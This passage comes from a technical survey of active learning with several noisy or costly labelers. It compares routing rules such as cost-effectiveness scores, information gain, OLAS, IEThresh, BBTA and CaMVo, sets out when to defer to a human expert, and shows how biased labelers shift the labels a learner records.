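$$R = \frac{c+1}{i+1}\cdot\frac{V(x)}{C(x,o)}\cdot\epsilon,$$

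where $\epsilon$ is normally 1 and drops below 1 when the learner has just met with silence and turns to someone who might not reply either.

The first fraction makes planning worthwhile. After nine correct labels and no wrong ones, it equals 10, and a single wrong label cuts it to 5. An early mistake therefore reduces the reward from every later purchase, which is a reason to pay for accuracy at the start.

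The learner observes only whether a labeler replied, not $c$ and $i$ separately, so it works out the likely number of errors from $P_c$. In the basic version, a labeler's answers don't change the learner's estimates for that labeler. This avoids the circularity of judging labelers by their agreement with a consensus or a classifier, but the learner never corrects a wrong initial estimate. A variant re-estimates the probabilities and solves the whole problem again after each reply, which takes much more computation.

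The number of states grows with the square of the number of items, so Wray and Zilberstein plan for 40 items at a time, which gives 1,681 states. They tested the method on predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year and on detecting spam, running each setting ten times. It matched or beat the original rules in the three original scenarios. Its advantage was clearest in the extreme test and in another with four labelers whose reply rates, accuracies and prices varied at random. All the labelers were simulated, and in those two tests the learner was given their true probabilities.

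### Accuracy on similar items, divided by price

Someone with a poor overall record may still be good at one kind of item, and cheap because of that record. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers* (2017), built a routing rule on this observation. It scores every pair of item $x_j$ and labeler $i$ by

$$Q(x_j, i) = \frac{q_i(x_j)\; r(x_j)}{c_i}, \qquad r(x_j) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x_j),$$

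and buys the pair with the highest score. The factor $r$ is the model's uncertainty about the item. The price $c_i$ rises with the labeler's overall accuracy, while $q_i(x_j)$ is an estimate of the labeler's accuracy on this particular item. To get it, the learner finds the gold items most similar to $x_j$ and checks which of them the labeler got right, giving closer ones more weight.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 12 standard datasets with five simulated labelers, who charged from 1 for the least accurate to 5 for the most accurate. The averages were:

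| Rule for choosing the labeler | Price per label | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness score | 1.48 | 90.5% |
| Most reliable labeler for the item, ignoring price | 3.59 | 93.9% |
| Best labeler overall | 4.83 | 88.3% |
| Random labeler | 3.00 | 73.9% |
| Cheapest labeler | 1.00 | 57.8% |

Choosing labelers by the score gave labels almost as accurate as those from the most reliable labeler for each item, at about 41% of the price. Matching labelers to items also produced more correct labels than always using the single best labeler. But on ringnorm, an artificial dataset, the labels chosen by the score were right 73.6% of the time, slightly less often than a random labeler's.

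Dividing accuracy by price can favor a cheap labeler who does no better than chance. On a yes-no question, a labeler who guesses at random is right half the time, and so scores higher than a perfect labeler if they charge less than half as much. This flaw is hard to see in the table, where each correct label cost 1.63 with the cost-effectiveness score and only slightly more, 1.73, with the cheapest labeler. Yet models trained on the cheapest labeler's answers were the worst of all.

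The rule also did best on real answers from the CrowdFlower platform, where workers had judged the mood of tweets about the weather, but this evidence is limited. After filtering, the data had 41 workers and 10,976 tweets, of which only 269 had a known correct label. Huang and colleagues used ten of those as the gold items for judging expertise and the other 259 to test the model. They also set each worker's price from that worker's accuracy on the test tweets, so the rule used information from the test set when choosing workers. The most accurate worker was right only half the time, on a question with five possible answers.

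### Nine cheap votes or one expert

A learner can also spend an expert's fee on several cheaper opinions. Suppose an expert is 95% accurate on a yes-no question and charges 10, while crowd workers are 75% accurate and charge 1 each. If the workers err independently, a majority of nine is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.75^k\, 0.25^{\,9-k} \approx 0.951.$$

The learner gets 95.1% accuracy for 9, slightly more than the expert offers for 10.

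This calculation depends heavily on the workers' errors being independent. Suppose all the crowd workers give the same wrong label on one item in ten, and are independent and 83.3% accurate on the rest. Each worker is still 75% accurate overall, but the majority of nine is right only 89.2% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 90%.

Such items exist. In the study of crowd workers by Totakura and colleagues, one news item reported that currency traders were more pessimistic about the dollar than at any time in 18 months. The dataset files it under "World". Nine workers answered "Business" and one answered "Sports". (Many readers would side with the nine.)

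A cheaper plan is to ask three workers and pay the expert only when they disagree. This beats both of the other plans when the workers' errors are independent, but it does badly when they share errors, because the expert is never asked about an item on which all three make the same mistake. The figures in the table are for an expert who is 95% accurate on every kind of item.

| Plan | Independent errors | One item in ten fools every worker |
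|---|---|---|
| One expert | 95.0% for 10 | 95.0% for 10 |
| Nine workers | 95.1% for 9 | 89.2% for 9 |
| Three workers, expert if they disagree | 95.6% for 8.6 | 87.7% for 6.8 |

In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015), the learner aims to reproduce the answers of a strong labeler, such as a physician, but can also ask a cheaper, weak one, such as a medical resident. It trains a second classifier to predict where the two would differ, and asks the strong labeler only about those items. This classifier leans toward predicting a difference, because missing one would put a wrong label into the data.

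This method compares the cheap labeler with the expert, so it can find a type of item that the cheap labeler consistently gets wrong, which voting among cheap labelers can't do. The savings depend on the cheap labeler's mistakes following a pattern that a classifier can learn. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the learner has to ask the expert about nearly everything. Huang and colleagues also object that a setting with only two labelers, one of them perfect, is too simple for many uses.

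### When a less accurate labeler is more useful

The trouble with giving credit for coin flips disappears if the learner measures how much an answer would tell it about the true label. Yan and colleagues proposed this in *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources* (2012), which chooses the item and labeler whose answer carries the most information about the unknown label. Information here means the expected fall in entropy:

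$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(Y \mid A = a),$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $A$ is the labeler's answer. For a yes-no question on which the model is evenly split, and a labeler with the same accuracy $p$ whichever answer is true, this becomes

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A labeler who guesses at random provides no information, so it now scores zero at any price. The 95% accurate expert provides 0.71 bits per label and the 75% accurate crowd worker 0.19. The worker still provides about 2.6 times as much information per unit of price. Dividing accuracy by price would have given the worker an advantage of almost 8 times.

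The formula also gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$. A labeler who is right 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits, as much as one who is right 90% of the time, because the learner can reverse the answers. By this measure, the best buy in Wray and Zilberstein's extreme test was labeler B. Both tasks had two possible labels, so reversing B's answers would have made them 99% accurate, at a hundredth of A's price. None of the rules in the experiment could use this, because they either ignored $P_c$ or treated a low value as a defect, and none reversed an answer.

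A labeler who is right 10% of the time can be as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, but only if the learner treats the labeler as usually wrong and the question has only two possible answers. If the learner assumes 90% accuracy, it will record the wrong answer nine times in ten. With four equally likely labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a 10% accurate labeler provides about 0.10 bits of information per answer, and a 90% accurate one provides about 1.37.

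An information rule relies on the model's current beliefs. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the 75%-accurate worker's answer is worth only 0.07 bits. That low value is reasonable if the model's confidence is justified, but if the model is overconfident, the rule undervalues the answers that could correct it.

A less accurate labeler can also be the better choice when the task is to compare two options. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, a labeler picks the better option more reliably when the rationality parameter $\beta$, described earlier, is high or when the gap in quality is large. A perfectly rational labeler always picks the better option, even if it is only slightly better, so the learner finds out which is better but not by how much. A less rational labeler sometimes picks the worse option, and the learner can estimate the gap from how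 often that happens.

A standard measure of what one answer reveals about the gap $\Delta$ is its Fisher information:

$$J(\Delta) = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

When the gap is 2, a labeler with $\beta = 1$ is right 88% of the time and gives $J \approx 0.105$. A labeler with $\beta = 4$ is right 99.97% of the time but gives only about 0.005, one-twentieth as much. When the gap is only 0.1, the more rational labeler is about 15 times as informative. A more rational labeler is therefore more useful while the learner is finding out which option is better, and a less rational one can then help it measure the difference.

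In a simulation in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, picking the labeler expected to reduce error the most gave better estimates than always asking the most rational one, averaged over 100 runs. In each run, the learner requested 100 comparisons between restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. It could choose among 21 simulated labelers whose rationality, $\beta$, was spread evenly from 0 to 4. When choosing by expected error, it picked labelers with high $\beta$ at first and lower $\beta$ as its estimates became more certain.

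The learner knew every labeler's $\beta$ exactly, all the labelers had the same tastes, and their mistakes depended only on the size of the gap. If a labeler errs through inattention or habitually prefers the longer of two chatbot replies, the mistakes give little information about quality, but a learner using this model would misread them as evidence of a small gap. The paper notes that the model leaves out systematic biases.

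### Sending the hardest items to the most accurate labelers

Labelers have limited time, so a learner usually has to divide a batch among several people. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called Optimal Labeler Assignment and Sampling (OLAS). Each item gets exactly one label, and labeler $i$ can label at most $c_i$ items per round.

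OLAS represents the chance of a wrong label with a noise function $\epsilon(a,e)$, where $a$ is the labeler's accuracy and $e$ is the model's entropy for the item. It can be any function that decreases with accuracy and increases with entropy. Having it increase with entropy assumes that items with high model entropy are also hard for people to label.

For a given batch, OLAS minimises the noise of the worst label. Ahadi and colleagues prove that the solution is to sort. The most accurate labeler takes the most uncertain items, up to their capacity, the next most accurate takes the next most uncertain, and so on. Suppose a label's noise is $e(1-a)$, where $e$ is the item's entropy and $a$ is the labeler's accuracy. If two items have entropies of 0.6 and 0.3 and two labelers are 95% and 70% accurate, giving the more uncertain item to the more accurate labeler produces noise of 0.03 and 0.09.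 Swapping the items produces 0.18 and 0.015, which doubles the noise of the worst label.

OLAS also chooses which items go into the batch. It selects the most uncertain items within a limit $\beta$ on the noise of each label (unrelated to the rationality parameter above). With the same noise function and a limit of 0.2, a 95% accurate labeler can take any item, a 70% accurate labeler only those with entropy up to 0.67, and a 50% accurate labeler only those up to 0.4. OLAS leaves out items that are too uncertain for any available labeler.

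Ahadi and colleagues compared OLAS with seven other methods on five datasets. They simulated labelers with accuracies between 50% and 95%, using a simple noise function, $e(1-a)$, and a more severe one. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of items flagged by the classifier that are truly positive) with recall (the share of all positive items that it flags).

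| Dataset | OLAS, simple noise | Best rival | OLAS, severe noise | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.778 | 0.404 | 0.707 | 0.326 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.144 |
| Sonar | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.302 |
| Spam | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.382 |
| Forest cover | 0.452 | 0.438 | 0.376 | 0.105 |

Some of these gaps are very large, and much of their size comes from how the simulation created errors. It made a label wrong whenever $\epsilon(a,e)$ was at least 0.2 and right otherwise. OLAS accepted only labels with noise of 0.2 or less, so by construction it bought almost only correct labels, while its rivals had no such filter. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds were not fully independent. They report that the methods ranked the same when they raised the error threshold to 0.25, but they describe 0.15 as a degenerate case. If OLAS's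 own limit stayed at 0.2, then 0.15 is also the only one of these settings in which it would have accepted wrong labels.

The simulated labelers don't behave much like people either. On a two-label task with simple noise, any labeler more than about 71% accurate never makes a mistake. With severe noise, all labelers below about 88% are always wrong on the items the model is least sure of. That probably explains why the rival methods' classifiers learned many of the radar labels backwards and scored at most 0.144, far below what random guessing would normally achieve.

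A test based on real people gave much closer results. It used 700 music clips from ten genres, which 44 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had labeled with a mean accuracy of 73%. Ahadi and colleagues set aside 140 clips to fit the noise function and ran the methods on the other 560, repeating the experiment 30 times.

| Items chosen by | Labelers chosen by | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Sorting by accuracy | 0.690 |
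| OLAS | OLAS | 0.682 |
| Random | Sorting by accuracy | 0.677 |
| Uncertainty | Random | 0.671 |
| Random | Random | 0.650 |
| Uncertainty | Majority vote of all labelers | 0.577 |

OLAS did slightly but significantly worse than plain uncertainty sampling combined with OLAS's sorting rule ($p = 0.008$). Its lead over uncertainty sampling with random labelers was not significant ($p = 0.07$). Sorting seems to have added two or three points, and the noise limit added nothing. Majority vote did badly, partly because it spent the budget on many labels for few clips.

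Even in this experiment, most of the answers were simulated. Each worker had labeled only some of the clips, so the data contained 2,946 of the 30,800 possible answers. When a method chose a worker who hadn't labeled the clip, the fitted noise function generated the answer. That function is based on the same assumption as OLAS, that errors depend on the worker's accuracy and the model's uncertainty, so using it may well have favored OLAS.

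Ahadi and colleagues also applied OLAS to sorting Ford warranty claims into 36 categories, again with simulated labelers. OLAS had the highest F1, at 0.103, but two other methods scored 0.101 and the differences were not significant. Choosing both items and labelers at random scored 0.094.

Ahadi and colleagues discuss a side effect of the sorting rule. Less accurate labelers receive only the easier items, so someone whose accuracy is underestimated early on may never get the chance to show skill on hard ones. The rule also sends items that the model has confidently misclassified to weaker labelers or to nobody, because these items have low entropy.

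### Routing questions to real crowd workers

Totakura and colleagues used no filled-in answers, because each worker had labeled all 3,000 items in a dataset. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify text. It started with 500 correctly labeled items and chose from a pool of 2,500 others over ten rounds, each with a budget of 100. The workers' prices ran from 1 to 10 in order of their accuracy, which the researchers measured on 500 separate items.

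Two of the eight methods, Huang and colleagues' score and ImpOr, aimed to pick the single best labeler for each item. ImpOr optimises the choice of items and labelers together. Another two, ActiveLab and incremental relabeling, could request several labels for the same item. The remaining four picked labelers at random. The table gives the average number of items labeled per round under each method, followed by the number labeled correctly.

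| Method | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items and labelers | 18.7, 13.3 right | 18.8, 13.5 right | 20.1, 11.4 right |
| Cost-effectiveness score | 16.4, 7.7 right | 10.1, 8.2 right | 17.0, 14.0 right |
| ImpOr | 10.1, 2.9 right | 14.2, 4.5 right | 27.6, 13.0 right |
| ActiveLab | 18.4, 6.6 right | 19.0, 8.0 right | 23.3, 10.2 right |
| Incremental relabeling | 4.3, 3.3 right | 4.2, 3.1 right | 4.1, 3.0 right |

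On the news articles, the cost-effectiveness score picked worse labelers than random selection did. 47% of the labels from its chosen labelers were right, compared with 71% for random labelers, and each label cost more. On the film plots the score worked as intended, with 82% of labels right, compared with 57% for random labelers.

Better labels didn't reliably lead to better models, though. ImpOr was among the top three methods on the news data even though 72% of its labels were wrong. The 500 correct labels at the start had already brought the model to nearly 89% accuracy, so the purchased labels could do little to raise or lower it. The top three were not significantly better than choosing everything at random ($p$ between 0.08 and 0.13), although they were significantly better with a budget of 50, 200 or 300 per round.

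On the film plots, incremental relabeling produced the best model with only about four items per round. Totakura and colleagues conclude that a small, clean batch can be better than a large, noisy one, and that a learner should probably combine several opinions rather than look for one ideal labeler. The result for ImpOr, which added about 14 wrong labels per round and finished last, fits this conclusion. The result for the cost-effectiveness score fits it less well. That method collected more than four times as many correct labels as incremental relabeling, and a higher proportion of its labels were right, yet its model was not significantly better than the random method's ($p = 0.37$). A rule that favors labelers who are likely to be right may select easier items, which improve the model less.

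Totakura and colleagues also limited the news task to the three most accurate workers. The cost-effectiveness score then produced a much better model, which suggests that it had not distinguished good workers from bad ones well. ActiveLab did slightly worse because only expensive workers were available, so the budget covered fewer items.

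## Finding out who is reliable while paying for labels

A routing rule needs estimates of how reliable each labeler is, and in practice the same budget often has to pay for both the estimates and the labels. A learner that always asks the labeler with the best record so far gets good labels now but finds out nothing about the others, and trying the others means paying for some bad labels. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. They usually study it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it.

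### What a greedy choice costs

Suppose one labeler is 80% accurate and another is 70% accurate, and each answers five gold items. The learner picks whoever scores higher and tosses a coin if they tie. The less accurate labeler scores higher 22.6% of the time and ties 27.3% of the time, so the chance of picking the wrong one is

$$0.226 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.273 \approx 0.36.$$

Over the next 1,000 items, picking the wrong labeler causes about 100 extra errors (300 instead of 200). A greedy rule that never tests the other labeler again gives no way to discover the mistake.

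If the learner keeps scoring the labeler it uses, it corrects some of its mistakes. Say the weaker labeler was lucky and got all five right, while the stronger one got four. The weaker labeler's score will fall toward 70%, and the learner will switch once it drops below the other's 80%. But if the stronger labeler was unlucky and got only three right, its score stays at 60%. The weaker labeler's score settles near 70%, so the learner doesn't switch. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, because the learner stops collecting evidence about labelers it has underrated.

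### IEThresh: ranking labelers by how good they might be

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009), in *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, addressed this with a method called IEThresh, short for Interval Estimate Threshold. It needs no gold items. Each round has four steps:

1. Score every labeler's past answers, giving 1 for an answer that matches the majority vote on the item and 0 for one that doesn't.
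2. Compute an upper confidence bound for each labeler $j$:

$$U_j = m_j + t_{\alpha/2}^{(n_j-1)}\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n_j}}.$$

3. Ask every labeler whose bound is close to the highest one, meaning $U_j \ge \epsilon \max_k U_k$.
4. Take the majority of the new answers as the item's label and update the scores.

Here $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the labeler's scores, and $n_j$ is the number of answers. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are few answers. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $U_j$ is the top of a 95% confidence interval. A labeler can have a high bound because they usually agree with the majority or because they have answered few questions. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, three labelers might compare like this:

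| Labeler | Agreed with the majority | Upper bound | Asked next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 0.88 | Yes |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | 60 of 100 | 0.70 | No |

B and C both score 60%, but B might still be as good as A. If B continues to agree 60% of the time, B's bound will fall to 0.74 after 50 answers, and the learner will stop querying B too.

The formula fails when a labeler's first few scores are identical. Two disagreements give a mean and a standard deviation of zero, so the bound is zero and the learner never asks that labeler again. The source code of scikit-activeml, an open-source Python library, prevents this by giving each labeler one made-up agreement and one made-up disagreement. After two real disagreements, the bound is then 0.94. (The library also adds 1 to every bound before comparing them, which makes its threshold more lenient. If the best bound is 1,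 a labeler with 0.8 stays in, while the formula above requires 0.9.)

Donmez and colleagues report that IEThresh reached a given accuracy with less than half as many queries as asking every labeler, and less than a third as many as choosing labelers at random. They found these savings on datasets such as UCI mushroom, a standard test of telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

IEThresh gives each labeler a single score for all items, so it can do badly when labelers specialise. Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama (2015), in *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing*, divided three datasets into three to five types of item and simulated 30 to 50 workers, each of whom was best at one type. They ran nine tests, pairing each dataset with each of three kinds of worker. In all nine, IEThresh did worse than a baseline that assigned workers at random and took a majority vote. A worker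 who did well on earlier items could be poor at the next type, and the worker who was good at it might already have dropped out.

### Choosing a worker as a bandit problem

Zhang and colleagues proposed bandit-based task assignment (BBTA), which keeps a separate record for each worker on each type of item. Bandit methods normally rely on observed rewards, but a learner without true labels can't observe whether an answer is right. BBTA therefore compares each answer with a weighted vote and assigns the worker a loss of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

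BBTA first asks all $K$ workers about a few items of each type and compares their answers with the majority. It then spends the rest of the budget one answer at a time:

1. Pick the item whose weighted vote is closest to a tie.
2. Draw a worker at random, where worker $j$'s probability depends on $L_j$, their total loss so far on this type of item:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta L_k}}.$$

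3. Add the worker's answer to the vote and find the worker's loss, $\ell$.
4. Add $\ell/p_j$ to $L_j$.

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly past losses affect the choice. Dividing by $p_j$ corrects for how rarely the learner asks some workers. If a worker had a 10% chance of selection and disagreed with the vote, BBTA adds 10 to their loss, to account for the nine times out of ten when the learner would have asked someone else. Every worker keeps some chance of selection, so a bad start doesn't exclude anyone permanently.

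The guarantee for BBTA concerns regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice of one worker per type, made with hindsight. With $S$ types and $T_2$ questions after the initial test, the main term of the bound is

$$2\sqrt{T_2\,S\,K\ln K}.$$

This grows more slowly than $T_2$, so the average regret per question goes to zero as the budget grows. But the bound can be very loose. With 42 workers and two types, it allows about 1,900 extra disagreements in 3,000 questions. With 300,000 questions, it allows extra disagreements on about 6% of the questions.

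The proof also assumes that a worker's loss on a question doesn't depend on whom the learner asked before. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because the weighted vote consists of earlier workers' answers. When an item has no answers yet, the first worker's answer is the whole vote, so that worker gets a loss of zero even if the answer is wrong. This may partly explain why BBTA did worst without the initial test in all nine simulations.

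More importantly, this regret counts disagreements with the vote, not wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues rely on a prior belief that most workers perform reasonably well, which was true in their simulations. If the specialties were evenly spread, the average simulated worker was right at least 60% of the time on every type of item, so a vote among many independent workers would usually be right.

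Under these conditions, BBTA beat the other methods in the six simulations in which workers either guessed outside their specialty or were right only 30% of the time on one type. When every worker was at least 60% accurate on every type, nearly all the methods except IEThresh did well. BBTA also did best on 204 real questions about sports, makeup and cooking with 42 Mechanical Turk workers, though the researchers used an algorithm to fill in answers that the workers hadn't given.

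BBTA's rule for picking items can waste money by repeatedly buying labels for an item whose answers are evenly split. A follow-up paper, *Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2015), instead picks the item whose leading answer has the smallest share of all the workers' weight, including workers not yet asked. This favors items with few answers, and it improved BBTA's results significantly.

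Low regret is also an imperfect goal in active learning, because the learner buys labels to train a model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that comparison with the single best policy in hindsight doesn't suit a learner that has to generalise well and ask few questions.

### Agreement scores for language models

*Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) uses agreement in a similar way to choose among language models. Its method, CaMVo, estimates a lower bound on each model's chance of labeling the current item correctly. It then queries the cheapest group of models whose weighted vote should be accurate enough, or all of them if no group qualifies. Low bounds early on lead CaMVo to query more models, which also gives it more evidence about their reliability. When it queries only one model, it leaves the scores unchanged, because a single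 model always agrees with its own vote.

On 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, seven models voting were right 88.18% of the time at a cost of \$9.14 per million input tokens. CaMVo was right 88.27% of the time for \$5.66. On 50,000 film reviews, CaMVo got 95.45% for \$2.83, compared with 95.62% for \$6.29 when all seven models voted.

On the film reviews, GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate (95.68%) and cheaper (\$2.50) than CaMVo. CaMVo couldn't detect this without true labels, because it scores each model against the vote. Elumar and colleagues attribute the weak result to correlated errors, which CaMVo assumes don't occur.

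### When to check a language model with a person

A learner may also have to decide, for each question, whether to accept a language model's answer or pay a human expert. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) developed KL-PBD for this choice in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. The language model answers every question, and they assume the expert is always right. The learner finds out whether the model was right only when it pays for the expert.

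In the experiments, the model answered each question 20 times, and the number of matching answers gave its confidence level. KL-PBD estimates the model's accuracy separately at each level. Suppose an expert costs a quarter as much as a wrong answer, so that asking one is worthwhile whenever the model is less than 75% accurate. Suppose also that the model's true accuracy at some confidence level is 60%. If the first expert review at that level happens to find a correct answer, a greedy learner will estimate 100% accuracy and accept every later answer there without checking. The overestimate lasts because the learner stops collecting evidence once it trusts the model.

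KL-PBD therefore acts on a lower confidence bound. If the model was right in a share $\hat h$ of $N$ reviews, the bound is the lowest accuracy $q \le \hat h$ that satisfies

$$N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \ln T + \ln\ln T.$$

$T$ is the total number of questions, and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ would explain the results so far. With $T$ = 100,000, the model must be right in 49 reviews in a row before the bound passes 75%. KL-PBD also accepts less accurate answers when the experts' waiting list is long.

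Saketos and colleagues tested two Qwen models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. Each run had 100,000 questions, and the datasets' own answers stood in for the experts. When all 20 of a model's answers to a medical question matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, taking the confidence score at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where confidence was a better guide to accuracy, taking the score at face value was competitive with KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six tests, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's, so the original bound probably sends too many questions to experts.

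*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies routing among language models when the learner can observe the quality of only $m$ answers. Its bound on regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the bound takes four times as much feedback.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can pay several experts, human or model, and correct their answers. Suppose an expert's temperature forecasts are consistently 3 degrees too high, with a further random error of about 1 degree. Their average squared error is 10, and subtracting 3 degrees reduces it to 1. If the learner's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4 and the expert's fee is equivalent to a squared error of 1, the expert is worth paying only after the correction. A learner that judges the expert by early results may stop asking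 before it has learned the correction.

Their method allows for this by adding a bonus for experts whose corrected error might still be low. On four test streams it cost less, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of correcting answers from the benefit of choosing experts well. The method also needs the true outcome every round, which is realistic for weather forecasts but not for most labeling.

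### When the scoring standard is wrong

All these methods score labelers against a vote, an expert or a later outcome. *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) acknowledges that agreement with a crowd establishes little. It assumes that labelers who have matched the crowd will keep matching it, which can be true even if the crowd is wrong. Human review is also an imperfect standard. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which divides product labeling between language models and people, treats human review as the truth but acknowledges that reviewers can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

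Exploration reduces chance errors in the scores, but it can't correct errors in the standard used to compute them. Suppose the 80% and 70% accurate labelers are again answering yes-no questions, and are scored against a standard that is wrong on 20% of items. If the weaker labeler makes all of the standard's mistakes plus a few others, while the stronger labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the standard's, the weaker labeler will agree with the standard 90% of the time and the stronger one 68%. The learner then picks the weaker labeler about 80% of the time after five comparisons each, and more than 99.9% of the time after 100.

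## How equally accurate labelers push the learner toward different answers

The two digit readers described earlier were equally accurate, but one returned more 1s than the other. How much this difference affects the learner depends on how the learner uses each answer.

### Two labelers who are both 78% accurate

Suppose the learner gives a yes-no item a 60% probability of being a yes, and this estimate is correct, so 60 of every 100 such items are yeses. Labeler A says yes to 90% of true yeses and no to 60% of true noes. Labeler B says yes to 70% of true yeses and no to 90% of true noes. Here are their average results on 100 such items.

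| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| True yeses answered "yes" | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| True noes answered "no" | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Correct answers | 78 | 78 |
| "Yes" answers | 70 | 46 |

Labelers A and B each make 22 mistakes. A wrongly answers yes 16 times and no 6 times, while B wrongly answers yes 4 times and no 18 times.

Let $r$ be the share of true yeses, $\alpha$ the labeler's chance of recognising a yes, and $\beta$ the chance of recognising a no. The share of "yes" answers is then

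$$r + (1-r)(1-\beta) - r(1-\alpha).$$

The second term is the false yeses and the third is the missed yeses. They add up to the labeler's error rate, so the recorded share can't differ from the true share by more than that rate. Labelers who are 78% accurate could therefore answer yes to anywhere from 38% to 82% of these items. At 95% accuracy, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%. Choosing accurate labelers limits steering, but only loosely unless they are very accurate.

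A and B are equally accurate, so the choice between them may depend on price. If A charges slightly less, dividing accuracy by price sends every item to A, and 70% of the recorded labels are yes. The information measure described earlier sends every item to B, because B's answer provides 0.28 bits about the true label and A's provides 0.21. In that case, 46% of the recorded labels are yes.

The tie also depends on the mix of items. If half the items were yeses, B would be more accurate, at 80% to A's 75%. If 70% were yeses, A would be more accurate, at 81% to B's 76%. A rule that maximises expected accuracy will therefore pick the labeler who leans toward yes when the estimated probability of yes is high enough, and otherwise the one who leans toward no.

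*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, describes a policy that gives each labeler $m$ a share $s_m$ of the work, chosen to maximise expected accuracy. With A and B, every split has an expected accuracy of 78%, but the share of yeses ranges from 46% to 70% depending on the split.

The policy also includes a fairness constraint that requires equal false positive rates across groups defined by an attribute such as race or age. A's false positive rate is 40%, four times B's, but A satisfies this constraint if its rate is 40% in every group. Another fairness constraint spreads the work over more labelers. If A and B each labeled half the items, 58% of the labels would be yes, close to the true 60%, but only because their errors happen to nearly cancel.

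Agreement scores may not separate such labelers either. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) gives an example with two equally common labels, yes and no. One type of labeler recognises every yes but gets half the noes wrong, and the other type does the reverse. Both are 75% accurate. With equal numbers of each type, both also agree with a randomly chosen labeler 62.5% of the time. Yet a "no" from the first type is always right, while a "no" from the second is right only two times in three.

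### Recording the answer as the truth

The simplest learner stores each answer as the item's label, so the whole 24-point gap between A and B carries over into its predictions. A classifier trained on A's answers estimates that items like these have a 70% chance of being a yes, and one trained on B's answers estimates 46%. Collecting more labels from the same person makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that person's bias.

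Taking a vote among a few similar labelers doesn't help much. The majority of three independent labelers like A says yes 72% of the time, and the majority of three like B says yes 48% of the time. With many more votes, both figures would approach 60%, because A and B are each right more than half the time on both kinds of item.

When labelers are usually wrong on one kind of item, majority voting makes errors on those items more frequent. If three labelers each say yes to 60% of the items whose correct answer is no, their majority says yes to 65% of them. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on writing clearer guidelines for crowd workers, warns that aggregation can amplify a bias that workers share. When one person's bias is consistent, the paper suggests detecting it and recalibrating that person's answers, which the learner can do with a confusion matrix.

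### Weighing the answer by the confusion matrix

A Bayesian learner treats an answer as evidence and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If A says yes, the learner divides the probability that the item is a yes and A says so, $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, by the total probability that A says yes, 0.70. The result is a belief of 77%. With the correct confusion matrices, the beliefs are:

| Labeler | Belief in yes after "yes" | Belief in yes after "no" | Average belief |
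|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.1%, in 70% of cases | 20.0%, in 30% of cases | 60% |
| B | 91.3%, in 46% of cases | 33.3%, in 54% of cases | 60% |

A "yes" from A counts for less because A says yes so readily. The averages come out equal for any pair of labelers, as two lines of algebra show. If $a$ is the answer,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid a)\big] &= \sum_a P(a)\,P(\text{yes} \mid a) \\
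&= \sum_a P(\text{yes}, a) = P(\text{yes}).
\end{aligned}$$

The learner's average belief after asking doesn't depend on the labeler's accuracy or the direction of the errors. The same is true of every later question, because the learner's belief before asking always equals the average of its possible beliefs afterwards. A learner that chooses each labeler based on the previous answers therefore still has an average final belief of 60%.

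This average is over items of which 60% are yeses. The answers still move the average belief toward the correct label for both kinds of item. When the correct label is yes, the average belief in yes rises to 71% with A and 74% with B. When it is no, that belief falls to 43% with A and 39% with B.

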